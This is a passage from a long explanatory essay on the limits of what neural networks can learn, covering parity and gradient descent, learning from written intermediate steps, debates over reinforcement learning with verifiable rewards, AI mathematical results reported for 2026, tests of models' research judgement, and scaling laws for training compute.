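What counts as simple depends on the measure. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use the fact that any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities. For a sum of ω parities of D bits each, they construct a transformer that computes the function and prove that its sharpness (how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weights change slightly) grows no faster than ωD³. Ten parities of two bits give 10 × 2³ = 80, while a single parity of ten bits gives 1,000. By this measure the single parity is much more complex, even though its program is shorter.

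Their guarantee that a network will generalise assumes an idealised learner, which finds a solution with weights no larger and a loss no sharper than in their construction. For one kind of function with 20-bit inputs, a version of the guarantee that relies partly on measurements becomes informative at 8,192 training examples. The fully proved version needs about 2 billion examples, far more than the roughly one million possible inputs.

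### From small networks to large ones

The evidence from larger networks is less complete. In 2020, Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network trained on over a million photographs. They found a unit that responds to cars and traced its strongest connections back to units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Those units depend on detectors for simple shapes and edges, which the network reuses for many other objects. This structure resembles a program that builds complicated operations out of simpler ones.

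Researchers have also found such mechanisms in language models, including the induction heads described earlier, but they can usually explain only a small part of what a model does. Furman thinks the rest may consist of programs that nobody knows how to read yet. He cites a study in which researchers applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Atari games. They learned little about how the games worked by disabling transistors one at a time, even though the chip was running programs.

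The comparison shows that a confusing network may still contain a program, but it gives no reason to think that it does. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case, because the network is tiny, the rule is exact and the weight decay is strong. Large models probably contain some general algorithms and a great deal of memorised material, but nobody yet knows the proportions.

### Why parity is hard for gradients

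Suppose that a network has to learn the parity of 10 hidden bits in a string of 100. The number of possible sets of hidden bits is

100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

or about 17 trillion. As noted earlier, Gaussian elimination can nevertheless find the right set quickly if all the labels are correct. Give each of the 100 positions an unknown, which is 1 if the position is in the hidden set and 0 if it is not. Each labelled string then provides one equation, because the unknowns at the positions where the string has a 1 must add up to an even or odd number, depending on the label. Slightly more than 100 equations are almost always enough, and solving them takes about a million simple operations.

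Gradient descent uses the examples differently. Write each label y as +1 or −1, and let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output on the string x changes as one particular weight increases. If the loss is the squared error, the only part of the slope that depends on the hidden bits is proportional to

the average of y × g(x) over all strings x

This average is large only if changing the weight tends to move the output towards the correct labels.

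Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so there is no correlation between them. A single g can therefore match one parity well or several parities slightly, but it cannot match many of them well. If g stays between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. Averaged over the 17 trillion candidates, the squared correlation is at most one in 17 trillion, which makes a typical correlation no larger than about

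1 / √(1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 0.00000024

An average over m random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√m. Reducing that error to the size of the signal would take about 17 trillion examples per gradient. A hundred examples contain enough information to solve the puzzle, but averaging them loses that information.

Theorists call a method that only sees noisy averages over the data a statistical query algorithm, and parity is the standard example of a problem that defeats such methods. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a related limit for gradient descent. They define the cross-predictability CP of a family of functions as the average squared correlation between two of them picked at random. For parities of k bits, CP is about 1 divided by the number of candidates. If each step uses m fresh examples and adds random noise of size σ to every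 weight, the final accuracy is at most

1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

where J is the total size of the gradient steps that the network would take if the labels were random.

If the hidden set can be any subset of the 100 bits, CP is 2^−100, and training on enormous batches gives an accuracy of at most 53% even when J is a million times σ. For 10 hidden bits the bound is much weaker, and it rules out almost nothing once J is a thousand times σ. The theorem proves that the difficulty becomes unmanageable as the number of hidden bits grows, but it doesn't establish how hard this particular puzzle is.

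The noise in the theorem can be extremely small. If we added the same amount to the labels, Gaussian elimination could round it away. Noise this small matters to gradient descent because the gradients for different hidden sets are almost identical.

Parity proves that gradient descent can miss a short program, but partial solutions probably help more on most of the tasks people care about. A nearly correct solution to parity does no better than chance, whereas a network that can detect wheels is already better at recognising cars.

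### Showing the steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate steps. For ten hidden bits, the first step can give the parity of two of them, the second can combine that result with a third bit, and so on for nine steps. At each step the network only has to find the right two values to combine. There are 4,950 possible pairs at first, and still fewer than 6,000 once the earlier results are included. By the same calculation as before, a typical correlation for the first step is about 0.014, which is 60,000 times as large as for all ten bits at once.

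*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li et al., 2026) derives how quickly the signal fades in a simplified transformer. If an answer depends jointly on r of m values, the signal shrinks in proportion to m^−r, and the number of examples required grows as m^(2(r−1)). With m = 100, and ignoring constants, an answer that depends on two values requires 10,000 examples, and one that depends on four requires a trillion. Leaving out one level of intermediate results can therefore make learning enormously harder. The omission matters less when the model can use a simple association instead. For example, a model can go straight from "Louvre" to "Europe" without mentioning Paris or France, but there are fewer such shortcuts in arithmetic.

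Writing out steps is slow, so researchers have tried to train networks to stop doing it once they have learned the task. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that this can work for parity. With eight hidden bits, the steps form a tree: four parities of two bits, then two parities of four bits, then the answer. Training starts with all these values visible. The next stage replaces the four lowest values with blanks, and the last stage also blanks the two above them. Each layer of the transformer learns to compute one level of the tree, so three layers can give the answer in a single pass.

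The researchers built much of the solution into this network. Its attention averages two values, each +1 or −1. The average is 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they match, and a fixed function converts the average into their parity. The network also computes the levels in a prescribed order. Training only has to find which values to combine, but gradient descent could not practically learn this from the final answers alone.

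Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer whose written steps are removed one at a time. They also trained more ordinary transformers to keep a running total modulo some number for up to 25 steps, and then gradually removed the steps. As the models wrote less, their accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution, probably because they had learned shortcuts that worked mainly on inputs like those in training. With the same number of weights, wide networks internalised the steps more reliably than deep ones, which suggests that the networks were not simply carrying out one formerly written step in each layer.

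If training first teaches a network an easier version of a task, the network can learn a program that gradient descent would not have found directly. Worked solutions in textbooks and computer code may help language models in a similar way.

The steps also have to be consistent. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study data from two sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. Learning from either source alone can be easy. But if each source covers different questions, learning to answer all of them can be as hard as breaking certain kinds of cryptography. For example, a mathematics dataset might have solutions in words for some problems and programs for others. The learner can imitate both styles, but each imitation may be reliable only on the problems its source covered, and the learner may not be able to tell which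 to trust on a new problem. The researchers prove that the difficulty goes away if the learner can choose questions and ask each source for its steps.

In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to find the steps by itself, and its chance of getting all of them right falls exponentially with their number, as in LeCun's formula. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with 16 linked parities, where a random guess has a 50% chance of being right at each step and a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right at all of them. After training on 1,024 worked examples, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, the small language model Llama 3.2 1B had learned only the format of the answers.

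They then showed the model most of a correct solution, so that it only had to complete the rest. The model could complete the last step by chance in about two attempts, so it received rewards often enough to learn from them. As it improved, they hid more of the solution. The model learned the whole task in fewer than 700 rounds of training.

The method also helped on some mathematics problems, but not when pretraining had already covered most of the problem types. Reinforcement learning can build on whatever a model already gets right occasionally, but it has much more trouble with a program that the model would almost never produce by chance.

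### A network that can learn anything learnable

Abbe and Sandon's limit applies to gradients averaged over many examples. When SGD uses one example at a time, the formula puts no limit on accuracy, because 1/m is 1. In the same paper, they prove that this kind of SGD is universal. This means that if some algorithm can learn a family of functions to a certain accuracy, in polynomial time and from polynomially many examples, then SGD can train some neural network of polynomial size to practically the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The network needs suitable starting weights, but these can be chosen without knowing which function in the family it will have to learn.

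The theorem covers parity, even though averaged gradients fail on it. The gradient from a single example retains the details of that example, and the network can use them. Abbe and Sandon choose the architecture and starting weights so that the network behaves like a computer that uses some of its weights as memory. Each gradient step then changes the memory as a step of the chosen learning algorithm would. To learn parity, the network could in effect carry out Gaussian elimination. This still works if a little noise disturbs the weights at every step.

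The starting weights of Abbe and Sandon's network already contain a learning algorithm, so SGD only has to run it. Ordinary networks start with random weights, and the theorem does not show that SGD could find such an algorithm from there. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that ordinary training will fail on any function that has almost no correlation with the functions that randomly initialised networks compute.

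The theorem is still useful for judging claims about a ceiling, because any proof that SGD cannot learn some efficiently learnable task must also assume something about the network, its starting weights or how it is trained. A pretrained language model, for instance, starts a new task with trained weights rather than random ones. It may already have learned procedures that help it learn, although the theorem does not identify them.

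### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find an algorithm, no longer than some limit, that behaves roughly as people do.

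Van Rooij and colleagues set a very low standard for success. Suppose a situation allows 100 possible behaviours, and a person might show any of five of them. Random guessing picks one of the five 5% of the time. The engineer's algorithm only has to do slightly better than guessing, and the learning method is allowed to fail most of the time. They argue that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in reality. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future will be "at best decoys".

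The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast solution would also solve a huge class of problems that most researchers believe can't be solved quickly. Anyone with a fast learning method that found a good program whenever one existed could solve it by training on some of the strings and testing the result on new ones. If the result beat chance, the source would have to be one that a short program can predict perfectly. Such a learning method is therefore almost certainly impossible.

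Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured, rather than on every source. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

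Guerzhoy points out that the same argument would also lead to false conclusions. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that learning to classify them is intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

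This objection defeats the proof as it stands. The idealised conditions make the engineer's job easier in some ways, but the requirement to succeed on any data makes it much harder. The result therefore sets no lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

A better proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely in mathematical terms, and to allow for learning methods whose built-in preferences happen to suit that behaviour. One possible approach is to look for things people do that are impossible to learn from examples. A person could work through a cryptographic procedure on paper, and nobody could learn to predict the results from the inputs alone. But, as with parity, learning might be much easier if the data included the person's written intermediate steps. The data might also contain a program for the procedure.

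Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, so the question remains open.

### The search problem

None of these results explains why gradient descent, which uses only local slopes, succeeds as often as it does. This is the search problem that Furman left open.

Furman narrows the problem by splitting the loss into two parts. The first turns the weights into a function, and the second compares the function's outputs with the correct answers. When the second part is squared error, moving all the outputs straight towards the correct answers always reduces the loss, so a learner that could adjust each output directly would never get stuck. Other methods, such as fitting polynomials, can use the same comparison without achieving what neural networks do, so he looks for the explanation in the first part.

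Training can change a network's outputs only by changing its weights, and changing one weight usually affects the outputs for many inputs at once. What the network can learn therefore depends on which combinations of output changes the weights can produce. Hardly any of these combinations bring the outputs closer to the correct labels for parity, but apparently enough of them do for photographs.

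Furman suggests that programs with parts in common may lie close together in the space of weights, with simpler programs on the way to more complicated ones. Gradient descent could then build a program in stages. Learning to detect edges might lower the loss a little and make it easier to learn to detect wheels, and then cars. Parity has no useful halfway programs unless the training data provide them, and the experiments with intermediate steps fit this explanation well.

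Furman calls the idea speculative. It does not yet explain why so many natural tasks should have useful halfway programs. It also needs a precise definition of when two programs are close, which Furman hopes will come from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights behave identically. Without such a definition, nobody can use the idea to predict whether gradient descent has a path to the program a new task requires.

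## Whether the training data limit what can be learned

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a model that only learned to write as people do would share their limits, even with unlimited text. Models have surpassed the people they learned from by combining many sources whose mistakes cancel out, and by practising on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it, but training a model to predict text does not guarantee that it will gain that ability.

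### Pooling many players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied pooling in chess. They trained small transformers on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in a record, and never saw a board or the rules. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score roughly 93% against them. The third model did not surpass the players it learned from.

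The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks an answer it considers less likely. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects people to play it. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, while 30% make one mistake and 30% make another. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.1, it does so with probability

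0.4^10 / (0.4^10 + 2 × 0.3^10) ≈ 90%

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that perfectly imitates its sources cannot beat the best of them at a temperature of 1 if all of them contribute equally in every position, because its expected result is then the average of theirs. At a temperature close to zero, the model in effect plays the move most popular among its sources. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, where it probably avoided serious blunders.

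Pooling can also combine different kinds of expertise. If chemists and lawyers guess at random outside their own field, a model that gives the most common answer to each question will beat any one of them on an exam that covers both fields. This may explain much of why language models seem to know more than any one person.

Zhang and colleagues think the third chess model failed because the players it learned from made less varied mistakes. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who often makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a player rated 1500 and a better one. The stronger players did choose from a narrower range of moves in common positions. The researchers also said their results were not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

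### Learning from a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can in principle go beyond the training data, because it rewards any answer that passes a check, even if no person has ever given that answer. AlphaZero surpassed human chess players in a similar way.

However, a language model that never produces a correct answer to a problem gets no reward to learn from. Researchers therefore disagree on whether training with rewards gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often.

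Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows why the number of attempts matters, using an invented test with only two problems.

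| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it.

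A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, these were 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid chain of thought, so lucky guesses do not explain its results. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, because code has to pass a series of tests.

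Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. The trained models were still far below that bound, solving far fewer problems in one attempt than the original models solved in 256. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning. But it requires a stronger model to begin with, so distillation alone cannot explain how the best models improve.

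### New abilities or better odds

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* after training a model for much longer. The model had 1.5 billion weights and received more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt, and it improved most on tasks where the original model was weakest. But on some mathematics benchmarks, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

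*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that both effects occur at once. During training, a model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times in a row, but lost the ability to solve others. As training went on, the losses increasingly cancelled out the gains, so the overall score hid both.

Some of these gains may be luck. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. It would then have about a 40% chance of solving it in the next 256 attempts without any training. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this difficulty. After training on only the hardest group of problems, the model had a higher overall score with 256 attempts than the original model on difficult benchmarks.

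Preventing the losses seems easier than producing the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that protects problems the original model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping those problems solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can help with problems the model never solves, as one did in the experiment by Amani and colleagues.

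Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the networks, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but had one by the end. The paper treats them as direct evidence that reinforcement learning can build new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed what models wrote without reshaping how they represented arithmetic errors internally. The two findings are compatible, because a network could gain some features while its representation of errors stayed the same.

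The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one may also matter less than it seems. Because errors compound over a long solution, as in LeCun's formula, making each step more reliable can bring a solution within reach for the first time, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. If it cannot correct its errors, its chance of solving the problem is

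0.7^50 ≈ 0.000000018

or about one in 55 million. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, the chance becomes

0.95^50 ≈ 7.7%

or about one in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would never have solved in practice.

Yue and colleagues were therefore right that reinforcement learning often narrows what small models can do, but their upper bound does not hold in general. The bound also depends on the number of attempts, as they recognised, because with enough attempts even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. A ceiling depends on whether models can combine reliable steps into results that people have not reached, and mathematics is the best test of this because people keep track of what nobody has proved.

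### The mathematical results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

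Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many possibilities, but most of the model's results required a general argument.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they considered normal for research mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which leaves much less room for error. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

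The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is one of the most important results in the release. The conjecture concerns puzzles such as finding many unknown whole numbers from 0 to 9 when each clue gives the difference between two of them, modulo 10. If all the clues are consistent, the puzzle is easy, because choosing one number determines every number connected to it. It becomes much harder if a few clues are wrong. The conjecture states that, when the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles in which nearly all the clues can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can.

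Proofs in this field often replace each value with a long string of bits, called a code, which a test can check by reading only a few bits. Researchers had several standard codes to choose from, but Dana Moshkovitz wrote, in messages that Aaronson published, that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. She had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, so her judgement that the code is new is strong evidence that the model did more than reproduce a known argument. People were also still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

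Pooling expert opinion cannot explain the model's results on matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, and researchers had found methods that take about n^2.37. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the best possible exponent was 2, so a model that pooled expert opinion would probably have answered 2. OpenAI's October release instead included a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November the company proved that no method can do better.

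Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly the limits moved. The hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to n is wrong by at most about √n, ignoring smaller factors. It can also be stated as a condition on the zeros of a certain function. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. However, Claude raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the condition from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

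OpenAI's October release included a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the error is at most about n^(7/8). For n = 10^24, that allows an error of about 10^21, compared with 10^12 under the full hypothesis. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

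These results also depended heavily on human work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on primes describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson explains that the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

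Models therefore learned mostly from human text, but this did not limit them to what people had already achieved. This is settled for mathematics, where models trained on human writing have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

### Work without an automatic check

Gary Marcus replied to the OpenAI release the next day in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or only "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain", in which case it might not generalise to anything else. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the architecture or training, or about whether the model had checked and revised its proofs as it wrote them.

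He also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate. The count of about 4,000 attempted problems partly addresses this, but his main objection still stands. Neither the proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 refute it, because Lean could also check that proof, and a game shows when the player has completed a level.

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a reader can understand it. Lean accepted the proof in the Unique Games manuscript, but Moshkovitz needed AI help to read the paper. She complained that the manuscript relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and that its citations were often irrelevant.

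The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and none of six recent models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The index therefore did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were for this work.

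Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor. On research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is especially serious when there is no automatic check, because a model that cannot recognise better work has little to guide its improvement.

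Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement more directly in *TASTE* by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, weeks after models had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

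The test is too small to show that the newer models have worse judgement than the older ones. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would get 46 right on average, with a typical deviation of about five. The best score of 60% is only about nine pairs better than guessing, so some of the difference between the older and newer models could be chance. The experts' labels are also opinions, and the proposal they preferred might turn out to be the worse one. But the newer models should have done much better if the abilities behind the mathematical results had carried over fully to judging research.

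The Epoch and TASTE results make Marcus's objection more convincing for research judgement. They do not support the stronger conclusion that training on checkable tasks has no general benefit, because neither test compared models with and without that training. Claude Fable 5.2 also averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks, which is far from a complete failure.

### How to tell whether the gains spread

A controlled experiment could measure how much reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming improves a model's other work. Researchers would take two copies of the same pretrained model and give only one of them this training. Both copies would then do tasks that no program can grade, such as planning a study, advising a client or writing a history of a disputed event. Experts would compare the results without knowing which copy had produced them. If they clearly preferred the trained copy's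 work in several fields, and by a wider margin as its training increased, the gains would have spread beyond mathematics and programming.

Comparing commercial models separates these effects less cleanly, because companies change a model's data, size and training all at once. Many also train on human ratings of open-ended answers, so a newer model's better essays might come from those ratings and have nothing to do with mathematics.

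Tests like Epoch's and TASTE can still provide evidence over time. Marcus would be wrong about research judgement if models met Epoch's standard on tasks they had not seen and also reached the human level of agreement on new pairs of proposals without training on similar expert labels. His explanation would look increasingly likely if mathematical ability kept improving while these scores stayed the same.

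Researchers could also make some questions of judgement checkable by comparing a model's answers with what happens later. For example, they could ask a model which of two proposed studies will produce the more useful result, then carry out both and compare the outcomes. But a study may take months, whereas Lean can check a proof without an experiment, so a model would get far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

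## How fast the cost of improvement grows

Even if a network can learn a task from the available data, training it may cost more than anyone could pay. Researchers have measured how quickly the cost of training language models rises as the loss falls.

### The loss formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss L to a formula with three terms:

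L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The loss is in nats per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor could not be certain of the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss.

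Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model gets less data. Making N 1% larger and D 1% smaller lowers the second term by about a% and raises the third by about b%. At the best split these changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The two terms therefore stay in the same proportion as compute grows. Since N × D is proportional to C, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting this N into A/N^a gives

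reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With the fitted values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90 times the compute. Halving it again takes another 90 times, which makes 8,100 times in total.

The figure of 90 is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, each halving takes about 49 times the compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the same data differently and got a compute exponent of 0.16, which means each halving takes about 76 times the compute.

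### Small falls in loss

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and was trained on more than four times as much data. The table shows the reducible loss the corrected formula gives for each model.

| | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss |
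|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

On a collection of web pages, Chinchilla's measured loss was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's. But it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Chinchilla did much better in conceptual physics, with 67% to Gopher's 49%, but worse in college mathematics, with 32% to Gopher's 37%. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, so the split between weights and data may not explain the whole improvement.

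A small fall in loss can matter a lot, partly because errors of reasoning barely affect the average, as Gwern pointed out. The floor also makes improvements look smaller. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen if random tokens were added to every passage. No model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount, and the percentage differences between models would shrink even though their abilities had not changed. Distance from the floor is therefore a better measure than total loss. By that measure, Chinchilla was about 14% better than Gopher.

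The floor limits how well anything can predict text, not how capable a model can become. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, a model would need superhuman abilities to reach that floor.

### Bigger models or more data

Kaplan and colleagues had published an earlier formula with no floor, in which the total loss falls as C^−0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and be trained on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing model size and data by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. Their rule of thumb was 20 training tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

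Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference partly on the learning rate, which Kaplan's team had lowered on the same schedule however long they trained a model. Later work found other causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result by copying his team's set-up, including how they counted weights and their warm-up. The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 50 million weights needs only a billion tokens, so its training would have ended before the warm-up did. The long warm-up made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the best amount of data seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

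Small experiments can still mislead researchers. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings for each model size. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate scaling law.

Predictions also depend on the form of the formula. Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for model size and data, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together helps more than this predicts. They raised the sum of these two terms to a fitted power. In their own experiments, this cut the error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but it hardly helped on another set of runs. At the scale of today's largest models, the two formulas give recommended ratios of data to weights that differ by a factor of 100.

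Developers often deliberately depart from the ratio of model size to training text that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. A smaller model trained on much more text is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Text, money and power

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes between two and three years. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, so a training run becomes about 20 to 33 times as expensive with each halving.

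Human text may run out first. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after allowing for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

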